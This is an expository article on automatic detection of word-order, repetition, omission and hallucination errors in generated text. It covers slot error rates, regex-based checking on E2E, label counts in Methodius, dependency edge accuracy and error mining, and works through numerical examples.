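# Automatic detection of errors in generated text: word order, repetition, omission and hallucination

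## What counts as an error, and what a detector compares the text with

Automatic error detection uses one program to find mistakes in text written by another. The text may be a weather forecast built from sensor readings, a translation, a summary of a document or a chatbot's answer. The field that studies systems that produce such text is called natural language generation (NLG). Detectors range from a few lines of code that count repeated phrases to LLM judges, which are large language models prompted to assess another system's work. Much of the interest in detectors comes from the time and money it takes for people to check the text themselves.

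Suppose a program receives a database record about a small museum. The record gives the name (Quayside Museum), the location (by the harbour), the year of opening (1987), the price of entry (free) and the closing day (Monday). The program writes:

> The Quayside Museum stands by the harbour and opened 1987 in. Entry is free, and entry is free. Visitors can eat in the rooftop café.

"1987 in" is a word-order error. The second "entry is free" is a repetition because it states the same content again without purpose. The missing closing day is an omission, and the café is a hallucination because nothing in the record supports it. The record is the source, and the program's text is the output. A correct description written by a person from the same record would be a reference. A span is a stretch of text that someone marks as wrong, such as "1987 in".

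### Errors and their causes

*Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, 2021) gives a definition that fits all four mistakes. It defines text errors as "countable instances of things that went wrong", which a reader can identify from the text, and which are wrong with respect to the data, an outside source of knowledge or the communicative goal. Because the goal matters, the same sentence can be an error in one setting and fine in another. Formal wording, for example, is an error if the task was to write informally. Because errors must be countable, the definition excludes faults such as bias or low diversity, which belong to a whole collection of outputs rather than a single text. An error analysis consists of finding the errors, sorting them into types and reporting how often each type occurs.

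The same paper warns against the words "omission" and "hallucination" because they describe how an error came about, which nobody can reliably tell from the output alone. In the paper's example, a player scores three goals but the data feed records only one, so even a perfect system will write a false report. The rooftop café could likewise come from a language model trained on descriptions of many museums with cafés, or from a template that somebody forgot to edit. Writers also use "hallucination" almost exclusively for neural systems, so the word suggests that a neural system produced the text. *Barriers and enabling factors for error analysis in NLG research*, a 2023 follow-up by van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues, recommends first recording the error in the text, such as a wrong name, and recording its cause separately.

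The warning is valid for claims about causes, but it has less force when the words describe a relation between two texts, because anyone who has both texts can check that relation. For example, a reader can see that the record gives a closing day and the output does not. Both words have only that visible meaning here. An omission is content that the output should convey but does not. A hallucination is content that the source contradicts or does not support or, if there is no source, content that is false.

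### Four standards of comparison

Every detector compares the output with some standard. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) collects 111 criteria that researchers use to judge language systems and groups them by this standard. Some criteria assess the output on its own. Others compare it with the input, with target outputs (called references here) or with an external frame of reference, such as a body of knowledge. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021), a form on which researchers record how they ran an evaluation, asks for a similar classification and gives factual accuracy as an example of a criterion that uses an external frame of reference. The four comparisons reveal different things about the museum text.

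| Compared with | Word order | Repetition | Omission | Hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The output itself | "1987 in" is ungrammatical | "entry is free" occurs twice | Invisible | Invisible, unless the text contradicts itself |
| The source | No help from a database record | The record gives the fact once | The closing day is missing | The café has no support |
| A reference | The reference has "in 1987" | The reference has the phrase once | Visible if the reference gives the closing day | Visible, but so is every harmless difference |
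| Knowledge of the world | No help | No help | No help | Visible only if the museum has no café |

A detector can find the omission only by comparing the output with the source or the reference, because nothing in the output suggests that a closing day is missing. Even with the source, a detector needs a rule about what the text has to convey. For a five-line record, the rule might be that the text must convey everything. That rule would not work for a summary, which leaves out most of its source on purpose.

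A reference already reflects that decision, because its writer chose what to include. But it is only one of many correct texts. Another good description might open with the free entry or call the museum "harbourside", and a program that counts shared words would give it a lower score for either. Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, adds that large language models now sometimes write better than the people who wrote the references, and closeness to the reference is then no longer a sensible measure of quality.

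The choice of standard can also reverse a verdict. Give a model a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, ask where Holmes lives, and suppose it answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination, since it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on factual questions might not, since it is true. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, use this case to argue that an evaluator must make three choices explicit. The first is a reference world *W*, meaning whatever document, database or set of facts counts as true. A view function selects the part of *W* that bears on the input, and a conflict policy *P* settles which information wins when two pieces disagree. A truth function *T* then gives each claim *c* in the output one of three values: true,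 false or unknown. For an input *x* and an output *y*:

*y* hallucinates with respect to (*W*, *P*) if and only if *T*(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim *c* in *y*.

Whether a claim is false or "unknown" can depend on whether the evaluator treats the record as complete. The museum record does not mention a café, so an evaluator who treats it as complete will mark the claim that there is one as false and count it as a hallucination, while one who treats it as partial will mark the claim as unknown and, by this definition, not count it. Summarisation research has usually been stricter, counting any unsupported span as a hallucination even if it is true. Two detectors can therefore report different hallucination rates for the same texts even when both work correctly. Readers often cannot tell which definition was used. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reports that the share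 of papers that explicitly define the term has declined steadily since 2021.

### Finding an error, locating it and naming it

A detector may report that a text contains an error, mark where the error is, or name its type. Knowing that there is an error is enough to hold the text back from publication. To correct the text, an editor also needs to know where the error is. A developer fixing the system that generated it needs to know both the location and the type.

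Omissions are hard to locate because the missing words are not in the output. In *Generation of Semantically Consistent Text and Its Evaluation*, a doctoral thesis on texts written from structured data, Huidrom (2025) has annotators mark the source content that the text fails to convey. Her general scheme also places an empty span in the output, roughly where the missing words would have been.

Huidrom classifies errors by the repair they need. Adding something fixes an omission, removing something fixes an addition (her preferred word for hallucinated content), and replacing something fixes a substitution, where the text misstates part of the source. This works as long as there is one obvious repair, but van Miltenburg and colleagues give an example with two. A sports report credits Player A with 2 points, but Player A scored 1 and Player B scored 2. Changing either the number or the name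 would make the sentence true. Some annotation schemes settle such ties with a fixed order of preference, names before numbers, which makes the counts consistent but does not show which mistake the system made. A program that disagrees with a human annotator about the type may therefore have found the right error and picked the other defensible label.

Tests of detectors often use the same four measures. In a test on 100 sentences, 20 of which contain an error, a detector might flag 24 sentences, 16 with an error and 8 without.

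- Precision is the share of flagged items that are errors: 16/24, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of errors that the detector flags: 16/20, or 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or 0.73.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of correct items that the detector flags: 8/80, or 0.10.

Precision and F1 depend on how common errors are. If the same detector checks 1,000 sentences from a better system, again with 20 errors among them, it still catches 16, but a false-alarm rate of 0.10 on 980 correct sentences now produces 98 false alarms. Precision drops to 16/114, or 0.14, and F1 to 0.24. A test set with many errors can therefore make a detector look better than it would be on a system that seldom errs. Rare errors still matter. Reiter points out that a medical system whose output is harmful in 0.1% of cases is not acceptable. When the items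 are spans and not sentences, the scorer must also decide how much the detector's span has to overlap the annotator's to count as a hit.

### Why researchers want automation

Few researchers analyse errors by hand. Van Miltenburg and colleagues reviewed papers from three NLG conferences, counting only those that presented a text-producing system as a main contribution. Error analyses appeared in 0 of 16 such papers in 2010, 1 of 20 in 2015 and 4 of 35 in 2020. Of these 71 papers, 42 did not mention any errors in the output. Gehrmann and colleagues later included larger conferences and found error analyses in about 23% of papers from 2021. The practice may be spreading, but the two samples are not directly comparable.

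In the 2023 follow-up, van Miltenburg and colleagues asked researchers what kept them from carrying out error analyses. Many of the 72 respondents skipped questions. Of the 32 who rated the effect of having more time, 26 agreed that it would make them more likely to carry out an error analysis. 24 out of 32 said the same about money, 24 about greater attention from reviewers, and 23 about a ready-made taxonomy of errors. The respondents were volunteers, and the team acknowledges that people who already cared about error analysis were probably more likely to answer. The survey therefore shows that some researchers face these obstacles, but not how common the obstacles are in the field.

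A program could save the time and the money, but someone must first decide which error types it should name, and researchers have not agreed on them. Huidrom compared 22 annotation schemes published up to 2022, half for machine-written text and half for human-written text. The schemes had between 4 and 39 error types. Eleven named types without defining them. Only two had compatible definitions, and those two shared a first author. Twelve were hard to sort even into the broad classes of accuracy (whether the text matches its source) and fluency (whether it is well written).

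Most of these problems are in the schemes for human writing, such as learners' essays. Of the 11 schemes for machine-written text, only 3 lacked definitions and only 3 were hard to sort. Most of the 11 covered omissions and additions, and about half covered repetition. The prospects for automatic detection are a little better than the totals imply, at least for omission and hallucination. Still, readers can rarely compare error counts from two studies without checking what each one counted.

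Many researchers have automated their evaluations anyway. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, analysed 3,334 papers and found that the share using LLM judges rose from under 1% before 2023 to 46% in 2025. The share with human evaluation fell from 51% in 2020 to 43% in 2025, and only 16% of the 2025 papers explicitly checked their judge against people. An LLM judge in their sense produces a rating, which is not yet automatic error analysis, because a developer cannot tell from a rating of 3 out of 5 which sentence is wrong or why.

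In 2021, van Miltenburg and colleagues doubted that automatic error analysis was possible for most purposes, though they knew of exceptions. Stevens-Guille and colleagues had counted repetitions, omissions and hallucinations automatically, and Shimorina and colleagues had automated an error analysis for shallow surface realisation, the task of turning an unordered syntax tree of dictionary forms into a sentence. Van Miltenburg and colleagues wrote in a footnote that this kind of automation was "still out of reach" for many other tasks, given the wide range of possible correct outputs.

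The footnote contains a prediction and a reason for it, and either could be wrong without the other. The prediction was made before LLM judges became common and may no longer hold. The reason is easier to test. If it is right, detectors should do well where the source determines what the text must convey, and get worse as the number of acceptable outputs grows. They should do worst in open-ended generation, such as storytelling or advice, where two correct texts may have no content in common.

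## Exact counts when the required content is marked in advance

The simplest working detectors count marked items. Suppose every text about the Quayside Museum had to give the closing day as the label `closing-day0`, which a later program would replace with "Monday". A string search for the label would then find any text that omitted the closing day, without analysing the English. Stevens-Guille, Maskharashvili and colleagues (2020) built an evaluation on this idea in *Neural NLG for Methodius*. Van Miltenburg and colleagues cite it as one of the two exceptions to their doubts about automation.

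### Labels in museum descriptions

Methodius is a rule-based program that describes exhibits to visitors as they move through a museum. It tracks what each visitor has seen, so it can point out that a coin comes from the same period as the previous one, or from a different period. Before writing, it builds a content plan, which is a tree of facts joined by discourse relations. These relations include similarity, which joins two exhibits that share a property, and contrast, which joins two that differ in it. The finished text expresses similarity with "like" and contrast with "unlike".

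Stevens-Guille and colleagues tested whether a neural network needs these discourse relations in its input. They trained LSTM networks, a type common before large language models, to turn content plans into text. Some networks received plans with the relations, and others received the same facts without them. In principle the facts were enough, since a network could compare two periods and work out whether they matched.

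The team generated training texts by running Methodius rather than paying people to write them, and collected about 4,300 pairs of plan and text. They then replaced names, dates and other stock phrases with labels such as `historical-period0`, using the same label in the plan and in the text, because many of the phrases were too rare for a network to learn from so few examples. This also meant they could count the labels.

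There were two test sets. The standard set has 799 plans with roughly the same mix of relations as the training data. The challenge set has 237 shorter plans, some with arrangements that are rare or absent in training, such as a plan that opens with a contrast. For each plan, the evaluation compares the network's output with the text that Methodius wrote, which serves as the reference. If a label occurs *n* times in the output and *m* times in the reference, the rules are:

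- **Repetitions:** if *n* is greater than *m*, add *n* − *m*.
- **Omissions:** count the labels that occur in the reference and do not occur in the output at all.
- **Hallucinations:** count every occurrence in the output of a label that does not occur in the reference.

These rules ignore everything except the labels, so an output can change the verb or the order of the facts at no cost.

On both test sets, networks given discourse relations made fewer of these errors than networks without them. Further training helped both groups. The most successful method was self-training, in which one network generates texts for additional plans and a new network trains first on those texts and then on the genuine examples.

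### Scoring one output by hand

In one of the paper's examples, the reference states that an imperial portrait depicts `roman-emperor0` and dates from `historical-period0`, like a coin the visitor has seen. The output conveys both facts and then adds "it was created in entity0-creation-time" twice.

| Label | In the reference (*m*) | In the output (*n*) | Repetitions | Omissions | Hallucinations |
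|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `roman-emperor0` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `historical-period0` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| `entity0-creation-time` | 0 | 2 | 2, read literally | 0 | 2 |

The output scores two hallucinations, because the reference has no creation time. But the repetition rule requires only that *n* is greater than *m*, and 2 is greater than 0, so a literal reading counts the same two labels again, for a total of four. If the rule applies only to labels that the reference contains, the total is two. Stevens-Guille and colleagues describe the output as a case of multiple hallucination, which fits a total of two better, but their written definition does not rule out four. A reader might instead count one hallucination and one repetition of it. Anyone who reuses the counts should choose a reading first, because the choice changes the totals most for the systems that hallucinate most.

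The omission rule also misses some omissions. Suppose the reference gives `historical-period0` twice, once for a coin and once for a portrait, and the output gives it only for the coin. The visitor never learns the date of the portrait, but the score is zero because the label still occurs once, so it does not count as an omission, and *n* is smaller than *m*, so it does not count as a repetition. Counting *m* − *n* whenever the output has fewer mentions than the reference would catch this error, but it would also penalise a writer who sensibly merged two mentions into one.

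Averaging the counts can also mislead, because a few very bad outputs can raise the mean sharply. The network with the best results on the standard set got stuck in two of its 799 texts, with 57 repetitions in one and 59 in the other. Those 116 repetitions add about 0.15 errors per text, and Stevens-Guille and colleagues report that they nearly doubled the network's mean error rate. The other texts must therefore have averaged only about 0.15 errors each. Someone who saw only the mean might think that the network made twice as many errors throughout.

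The share of texts with at least one error is much steadier, since two outputs can change it by at most 0.25 percentage points. But it doesn't distinguish a text with 59 repetitions from a text with one. The two figures should be reported together, and an appendix does give the number of outputs with none of the three errors.

### Errors that leave the labels unchanged

If the imperial portrait text began its comparison with "unlike" instead of "like", visitors would read that the portrait and the coin come from different periods. Every label would still be present, so the score would be zero. Stevens-Guille and colleagues therefore wrote a separate check that records whether the reference and the output each contain "like", "unlike" or neither.

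With discourse relations in the input, even the network without self-training made only 12 mistakes on the 799 standard texts, and the two best networks made zero and two. Networks without the relations sometimes wrote the opposite of the correct word. One of them wrote that a marriage cauldron was in `museum0`, unlike the other exhibits, which were in `museum0`. This output has one `museum0` too many, so the label count registers a repetition. A developer would then look for redundant wording, when the real fault is that the text contradicts itself.

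The two checks can also rank systems differently. On the challenge set, one of the networks without discourse relations handled "like" and "unlike" about as well as its counterpart with relations. On the label counts, the networks with relations still did significantly better.

In *Neural Methodius Revisited* (2021), a follow-up on the same corpus, Maskharashvili, Li and colleagues replaced the LSTM networks with T5-Large, a language model pretrained on a large amount of ordinary text. Artificial labels would not have appeared in that text, so the team turned each label into a fixed phrase such as "bronze" or "Apollo". The three counts still worked because each phrase always had the same form.

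A pretrained model can also write words that a count of known phrases will miss, so the team added a count of strings that never occur in the corpus. Trained on 1% of the data, about 42 examples, the models with tree-shaped plans produced around 100 such strings on average. With all the data, the models usually produced none.

They also noticed that none of these counts can detect when all the expected words appear but are attached to the wrong objects. In one output, the vessel that the text should describe became an imperial portrait, and the imperial portraits used for comparison became vessels. Detecting this error required an additional check. More training data did not reliably remove it, and one type of model trained on the full data still made as many as 10 such mistakes in a run on the 237 challenge texts.

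The follow-up also narrows the original finding about discourse relations. When the plans were written out as plain sentences and training data was scarce, T5 did better on every measure with the relations than without them. With the full training set, it performed about equally well either way.

### Slot error rate in dialogue systems

Researchers on dialogue systems were already counting labels before the Methodius study. Wen, Gašić and colleagues (2015), in *Semantically Conditioned LSTM-based Natural Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, trained a network to phrase the replies of a system that gives information about restaurants and hotels in San Francisco. The input consists of a dialogue act, such as informing or confirming, and a list of slots with their values, such as the area or the phone number. Before training, the team replaced the values with slot labels, so a program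 could count the slots by exact matching. The slot error rate is

ERR = (*p* + *q*) / *N*

where *p* is the number of missing slots, *q* the number of redundant ones and *N* the number of slots in the input. If the input has a name, a phone number, an address and an area, and the reply gives the name twice and leaves out the area, the rate is (1 + 1)/4, or 0.5.

In the restaurant test, an older statistical generator had an error rate of 8.70%, and the best new network had 0.46%. For hotels the rates were 5.35% and 0.41%. Before errors were counted, each system wrote 20 candidate replies and kept the best five, using a score designed by Wen and colleagues that heavily penalized slot errors. A low rate therefore reflects this filtering as well as the quality of the generator. Human judges also found the new network slightly more informative than the old generator, rating them 2.58 and 2.46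 on a scale up to 3.

Exact matching cannot handle every slot. For example, a reply can say that a restaurant "does not allow kids" or express this in many other ways, with no set value to replace with a label. The same is true when a user does not care about a feature. Wen and colleagues report that such slots often caused errors in an earlier generator that relied on matching, so the rate leaves out some of the content that most needs checking. *Multi-domain Neural Network Language Generation for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2016) nevertheless applied the same measure to laptops and televisions.

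### Patterns for free wording

The E2E (end-to-end) dataset contains about 51,000 pairs of a restaurant record and a description written by crowd workers. A record has up to eight attributes. The restaurant's name and the nearby landmark usually appear in the text word for word, but the other attributes often do not. For example, a writer can turn a price range of "less than £20" into "cheap", or "family-friendly: no" into "adults only".

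Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, needed to find content errors in the output of the 21 systems in the E2E Challenge, a public competition on this data. They adapted a script that uses regular expressions, which are search patterns that each match a family of strings. For each value of an attribute, the script has a list of patterns for the ways in which a text might express it. The team extended the lists by working through 500 examples. From the matches they computed

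SER = (missed + added + value errors + repetitions) / slots

where a value error is, for example, a low price in the text and a high one in the record. They note that the result is only an estimate, because no list of patterns covers every correct wording. Wen and colleagues did not have this problem because they could count the labels directly.

Dušek, Howcroft and Rieser (2019), in *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation*, used nearly the same formula but left out repetitions. A text that gives the area twice can therefore have a different slot error rate under each definition.

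The patterns can miss content that is paraphrased. In the study's example, the record for a coffee shop called Cotto gives the price range as "less than £20", and a crowd worker wrote "with a price range of £20". The script did not recognise any price in this text, so it counted a slightly wrong price as a missing one. Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, found a false alarm with the same cause. A system described a restaurant as serving food "for all the family", and the script marked family-friendliness as omitted.

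Additions cause the opposite problem, because the script misses those it has no pattern for. It can find an added price or area, but it ignored "beautiful" and "with full service", which match no attribute. Dušek and Kasner tested an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, as a replacement for the patterns. Of the 100 outputs they examined on which the model and the script disagreed, 33 involved faulty patterns.

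The script fails far more often on human-written text than on the output of TGen, a neural generator. When Dušek and colleagues checked it by hand, they found that it had misjudged at least one attribute in 39 of 200 human-written descriptions, but had made two mistakes on 400 TGen outputs. Dušek and Kasner later used the same two samples, with expert annotations, to measure how well the script separates faulty texts from correct ones. The counts below follow from the accuracy, precision and recall they report.

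| Texts | Faulty texts flagged | Correct texts flagged (false alarms) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 written by people | 80 of 80 | 23 of 120 (19%) | 88.5% |
| 400 written by TGen | 38 of 38 | 2 of 362 (0.6%) | 99.5% |

The script caught every faulty text in both samples, but its false-alarm rate was about 35 times higher on human writing. The larger share of faulty texts among the human descriptions cannot explain the gap, because the false-alarm rate does not depend on how common errors are. The domain and the script were the same, and the main difference was the variety of wording. In the E2E Challenge, TGen used only 83 distinct words and punctuation marks in all its outputs, not counting restaurant names, while a sample with one human description per record used 542.

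This is good evidence for the reason van Miltenburg and colleagues gave for their doubts. It also shows that variety in wording causes problems even when the content doesn't vary, since the human writers and TGen were describing the same kind of record.

A second handwritten script, from the team that won the challenge, searches for keywords and checks only whether the required facts are present. It made no errors on the TGen outputs but missed 36 of the 80 faulty human-written texts.

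A perfect score from a script can therefore mean that a system's wording is predictable. One challenge entry, TUDA, filled a small set of handwritten templates, and the script marked 100% of its outputs as complete and free of additions. Crowd workers marked only 74% that way. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser suspect that the script's patterns happened to cover all of TUDA's templates. The crowd's answers are not a reliable standard either, because nobody checked them, and Dušek and Kasner note that the workers overestimated the number of errors. For the weakest system, the script marked fewer outputs as correct than the crowd did, 5% compared with 26%. The two methods ranked the systems in broadly similar order, so the script is more useful for comparing systems than for deciding whether a single text is right.

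Even so, the script helped show where omissions come from. Dušek and colleagues used it to correct the records in the training data so that they matched what the crowd workers had actually written. Training TGen on the corrected data reduced its slot error rate on the original test set from 4.27% to 0.12%. Almost all the errors before the correction were missing slots. A manual check of 100 outputs found 22 missing slots and no added or wrong ones before the correction, and no slot errors after it. TGen had apparently learned to omit facts because the crowd workers had omitted them. The script was reliable enough to show this because TGen's wording was so uniform.

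### Current use and the conditions for counting

Slot counts are still in use. *Impact of enriched meaning representations for language generation in dialogue tasks* (Vázquez and Torres, 2026) reports slot accuracy, the share of input values that appear in the output, on E2E and three other dialogue datasets. It also checks whether a classifier can recover the dialogue act from the output, since a reply can contain every value and still ask a question where it should have given information.

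Other researchers now use language models for this task. *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025) prompts a model to answer 1 or 0 for omissions and again for additions. Efimov-Zhang, Song and Gardent (2026), in *XQDT*, train a model to label each item in a record as correct, incorrect or omitted and to list any extra content. Part of their training data comes from the E2E records that the pattern script corrected, so the new detector has probably learned some of the script's mistakes. They also audited 180 of their artificial training examples and found additional unlabelled errors in 26.

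Counting remains the better choice if four conditions hold. First, someone must decide which items the text has to convey before the system writes anything. In Methodius and E2E, the text must convey everything in the input, whereas a summariser has no list of required items.

The second condition is that each item has one recognisable form, or few enough to list by hand. Labels guarantee this, but patterns only approximate it, and their accuracy on one system does not carry over to another. Anyone applying an old script to a new generator should check a sample of that generator's outputs by hand, especially if its wording is more varied than TGen's.

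Third, anything the system might wrongly add must come from the same inventory as the required items. The LSTM networks on Methodius met this condition for names and dates, which they could express only through labels. A model that writes ordinary words can wrongly mention a rooftop café, and the hallucination count will stay at zero if no label or pattern exists for cafés.

Finally, a text that contains the right items must also have the right meaning. Methodius outputs failed this condition when they confused "like" with "unlike" and when they swapped the vessel and the portrait. A developer can write a check for each such error, but only after somebody has noticed it in the outputs.

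## Word-order errors: correlations across 174 system runs

A label count gives the same result for "opened in 1987" and "opened 1987 in", because both contain the same words. To find word-order errors, a program needs some record of where the words belong. Researchers have studied the problem mostly through shallow surface realisation, the second exception that van Miltenburg and colleagues named. In this task, the input tree supplies every word in its dictionary form, so a system only has to order the words and inflect them.

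The input for "The museum opened quietly in 1987" would look like this:

```
open
├── museum    (subject)
│   └── the   (determiner)
├── quietly   (adverbial modifier)
└── 1987      (time phrase)
    └── in    (case marker)
```

Every word in the input tree except the top one depends on another word, called its head. "Quietly" depends on "open", and "in" depends on "1987". The branches are in no meaningful order, so the system must work out that "in" goes before "1987". The input also marks features such as past tense, which the system uses to produce "opened". "The museum quietly opened in 1987" would be just as correct as the original.

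In *An Error Analysis Framework for Shallow Surface Realization* (2021), Shimorina, Parmentier and Gardent analysed 174 runs from public competitions held in 2018 and 2019. A run is one system's output on one collection of sentences, and the collections cover 15 languages. Competition organisers publish average scores, which identify the best system but not the constructions the others get wrong. Shimorina and colleagues therefore looked for features of the input trees that correlate with low scores. *The Third Multilingual Surface Realisation Shared Task (SR'20)* (2020) later used the same kind of input.

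The method produces a list of difficult constructions, which is more useful to a developer than to an editor because it does not mark errors in individual sentences. It also ignores inflection, which other competitions already covered. Before scoring, the team converted every output word to its dictionary form and removed the punctuation.

### Dependency edge accuracy

The analysis uses two automatic scores that compare the output with a single reference, the original sentence from which the organisers made the tree. BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how many of the output's sequences of one to four words also occur in the reference, and penalises outputs that are too short. Dependency edge accuracy uses the tree's edges, which are links between pairs of words. It is the share of edges in the reference that recur in the output with the same two words in the same order and the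 same distance apart.

In the paper's example, the reference has eight words and seven edges. It contains the phrase "Franklin High School", but the output has "High Franklin School". "Franklin" should be two words before "School" and "High" one word before it, so the swap breaks both edges. The other five are intact, so the accuracy is 5/7, or 0.71.

The museum sentence shows an effect that exact distance matching can have. In the table, −1 means the dependent is one word before its head, and +3 means it is three words after.

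| Edge (dependent, head) | Reference: "The museum opened quietly in 1987" | "The museum quietly opened in 1987" | "The museum opened quietly 1987 in" |
|---|---|---|---|
| the, museum | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| museum, open | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| quietly, open | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| in, 1987 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 1987, open | +3 | +2 | +2 |
| Accuracy | | 2/5 = 0.40 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The correct sentence scores 0.40 and the ungrammatical one 0.60. Moving one word, "quietly", in front of the verb changes the verb's distance from each of its three dependents.

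Shimorina and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation between the scores separately for each run and took the median. This correlation is 1 if two measures rank the sentences identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. Edge accuracy had a correlation of 0.68 with BLEU, but only 0.20 with human ratings of adequacy (whether the output preserves the meaning) and 0.24 with human ratings of fluency. BLEU also correlated only weakly with the human ratings.

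The team recommends reporting edge accuracy alongside BLEU because developers can break edge accuracy down by grammatical relation. That is a good reason, but the correlation of 0.68 between the two scores is weak evidence that edge accuracy finds real errors. Both scores compare the output with the same reference, so both fall when a system chooses a different but equally good word order.

The weak correlations with human ratings are also hard to interpret. The raters read finished sentences, including any inflection errors, and were not judging word order in particular. The competitions collected ratings for only some of the languages. Shimorina and colleagues acknowledge that confirming these results might take a human evaluation focused on word order.

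### Relations with low accuracy

Averaged over all the runs, accuracy varies widely between relations. The table gives ten of the 35 that the team reports.

| Relation | Example of the dependent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| List | an item in a list of contact details | 17.75% |
| Adverbial clause | "when the rain stopped" | 32.52% |
| Phrase of time, place or manner | "in 1987" | 42.39% |
| Adverbial modifier | "quietly" | 44.84% |
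| Coordination | "vases" in "coins and vases" | 45.77% |
| Subject | "the museum" in "the museum opened" | 51.80% |
| Object | "coins" in "it displays coins" | 57.87% |
| Adjective | "old" in "old coins" | 61.68% |
| Determiner | "the" | 73.51% |
| Case marker | "in" | 74.15% |

The ranking was similar in all the collections, so an improvement on one relation might help in many languages. The averages include weak systems, so the best systems would do better than the table suggests.

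Shimorina and colleagues attribute the lowest scores to rarity. For example, the list relation occurs 4,914 times in their counts, while case markers occur 465,583 times. But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because classifiers, which languages such as Chinese place between a number and a noun, occur only 1,668 times and reach 67.47%. Classifiers have a predictable position next to a particular word, whereas an adverbial clause can come before or after the main clause. The clause's verb may also be many words away from its head, so any change in between alters the distance. Part of the gap between clauses and case markers probably comes from how the score works.

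To measure how freely a relation can be ordered, the team calculated its entropy. Let *p*(L) be the proportion of cases in which the dependent stands to the left of its head, and *p*(R) the proportion in which it stands to the right. The entropy of relation *d* is

*H*(*d*) = −*p*(L) log₂ *p*(L) − *p*(R) log₂ *p*(R)

If adjectives come before the noun 20 times in a collection and after it 80 times, the entropy is *H* = −0.2 × log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 × log₂ 0.8 = 0.46 + 0.26 = 0.72. A relation that always has the same order has an entropy of 0, and one that is evenly split has an entropy of 1.

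If free word order makes a relation harder, accuracy should fall as entropy rises. This pattern did not appear in Japanese, where the average entropy was only 0.02. In Czech, which had the highest average at 0.52, two systems showed clear negative correlations between entropy and accuracy, of −0.54 and −0.60.

These correlations may arise because systems failed to learn when each order is appropriate, or because they chose good orders that differ from the reference. Shimorina and colleagues concede that the low accuracy of freely ordered relations may be an artefact of having only one reference per sentence.

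Callaway (2005), in *The Types and Distributions of Errors in a Wide Coverage Surface Realizer*, examined 629 English sentences in which a rule-based generator's output differed substantially from the reference. The position of a movable phrase caused the difference in 110 of them. He judged 55 of these orders acceptable and 55 bad. The acceptable orders differed from the reference by 39 characters on average and the bad ones by 25, so the automatic score penalised the acceptable orders more heavily. The even split is not a general rate, because Callaway had left out small differences. The results still show that distance from one reference is a poor guide to whether a phrase is misplaced.

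Comparing systems on the same sentences partly avoids the problem. On the Indonesian collection, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was between −0.62 and −0.67 for three systems, but −0.31 and −0.36 for two others. All five had the same references, so the references alone cannot explain the difference. The first three probably have more trouble with free word order, and their developers would have a reason to look at those relations.

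### Complex sentences and crossing links

Shimorina and colleagues also expected complicated trees to be harder. They measured the number of words, the depth of the tree, the average distance between heads and dependents, and several related properties. None of these correlated with the scores over all the runs, but some did within individual languages. In Czech, their correlations with BLEU ranged from −0.43 to −0.57. The team suspects that complexity matters more where systems perform badly in general.

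Crossing links had a more consistent effect. In "A book appeared about the harbour yesterday", the phrase "about the harbour" belongs to "book", and "yesterday" belongs to "appeared". These two links cross when drawn as arcs above the sentence. The team compared sentences with and without crossing links in collections where more than 5% of sentences have them. Sentences with crossing links had a lower median BLEU in all 25 comparisons outside one Russian collection. IMS, a system that could not produce crossing links, dropped from 0.84 to 0.56 on one Korean collection. Its developers later extended it to handle them, and its performance improved greatly.

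On the Russian collection, the median BLEU score of IMS was almost the same for sentences without crossing links (0.76) and with them (0.77). This collection also had human ratings, adjusted for the strictness of each rater. In these ratings, the median fluency of IMS fell from 0.42 to 0.18 on sentences with crossing links, and its adequacy fell from 0.58 to 0.37. Another system, BME-UW, received slightly better fluency ratings and clearly better adequacy ratings on sentences with crossing links, but its BLEU score also barely changed.

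### Error mining, from broken grammars to low scores

Edge accuracy deals with one link at a time. To find combinations of links that cause problems, such as an adverbial clause with its own subject, Shimorina and colleagues used error mining, a technique invented for debugging handwritten grammars. Van Noord introduced it in 2004 for parsers, programs that analyse sentence structure. He calculated how often the parser succeeded on sentences containing a given sequence of words. A low success rate pointed to a gap in the grammar.

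Gardent and Narayan (2012), in *Error Mining on Dependency Trees*, adapted the idea to a rule-based generator. Their generator sometimes produced no sentence, which made failures easy to identify. For each subtree, they calculated a suspicion rate, which is the number of times the subtree occurs in failed inputs divided by the number of times it occurs overall.

Among noun phrases, the tag for coordinating conjunctions such as "and" occurred 1,774 times in failures and 9 times in successes, a suspicion rate of 0.99. A bug in a part of the grammar shared by all the conjunction rules was the cause. The possessive "'s" had an equally high suspicion rate, because the competition data attached it to a different word from the one the generator required. After the team dealt with both problems, failures on a set of 24,995 noun phrases dropped from 8,361 to 3,401.

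The simple rate has a weakness: a subtree that occurs twice and fails twice gets the maximum value. Narayan and Gardent (2012), in *Error Mining with Suspicion Trees*, replaced it with a score that gives more weight to frequent subtrees. For a subtree *f*,

*S*(*f*) = ½ [ (*c*(*f* | fail) / *c*(*f*)) × ln *c*(*f*) + (*c*(¬*f* | pass) / *c*(¬*f*)) × ln *c*(¬*f*) ]

Here *c*(*f*) is the number of sentences that contain the subtree, and *c*(*f* | fail) is the number of those that failed. The symbol ¬*f* stands for sentences without the subtree, so *c*(¬*f* | pass) is the number of those that succeeded. The score is high if sentences with the subtree tend to fail and those without it tend to succeed.

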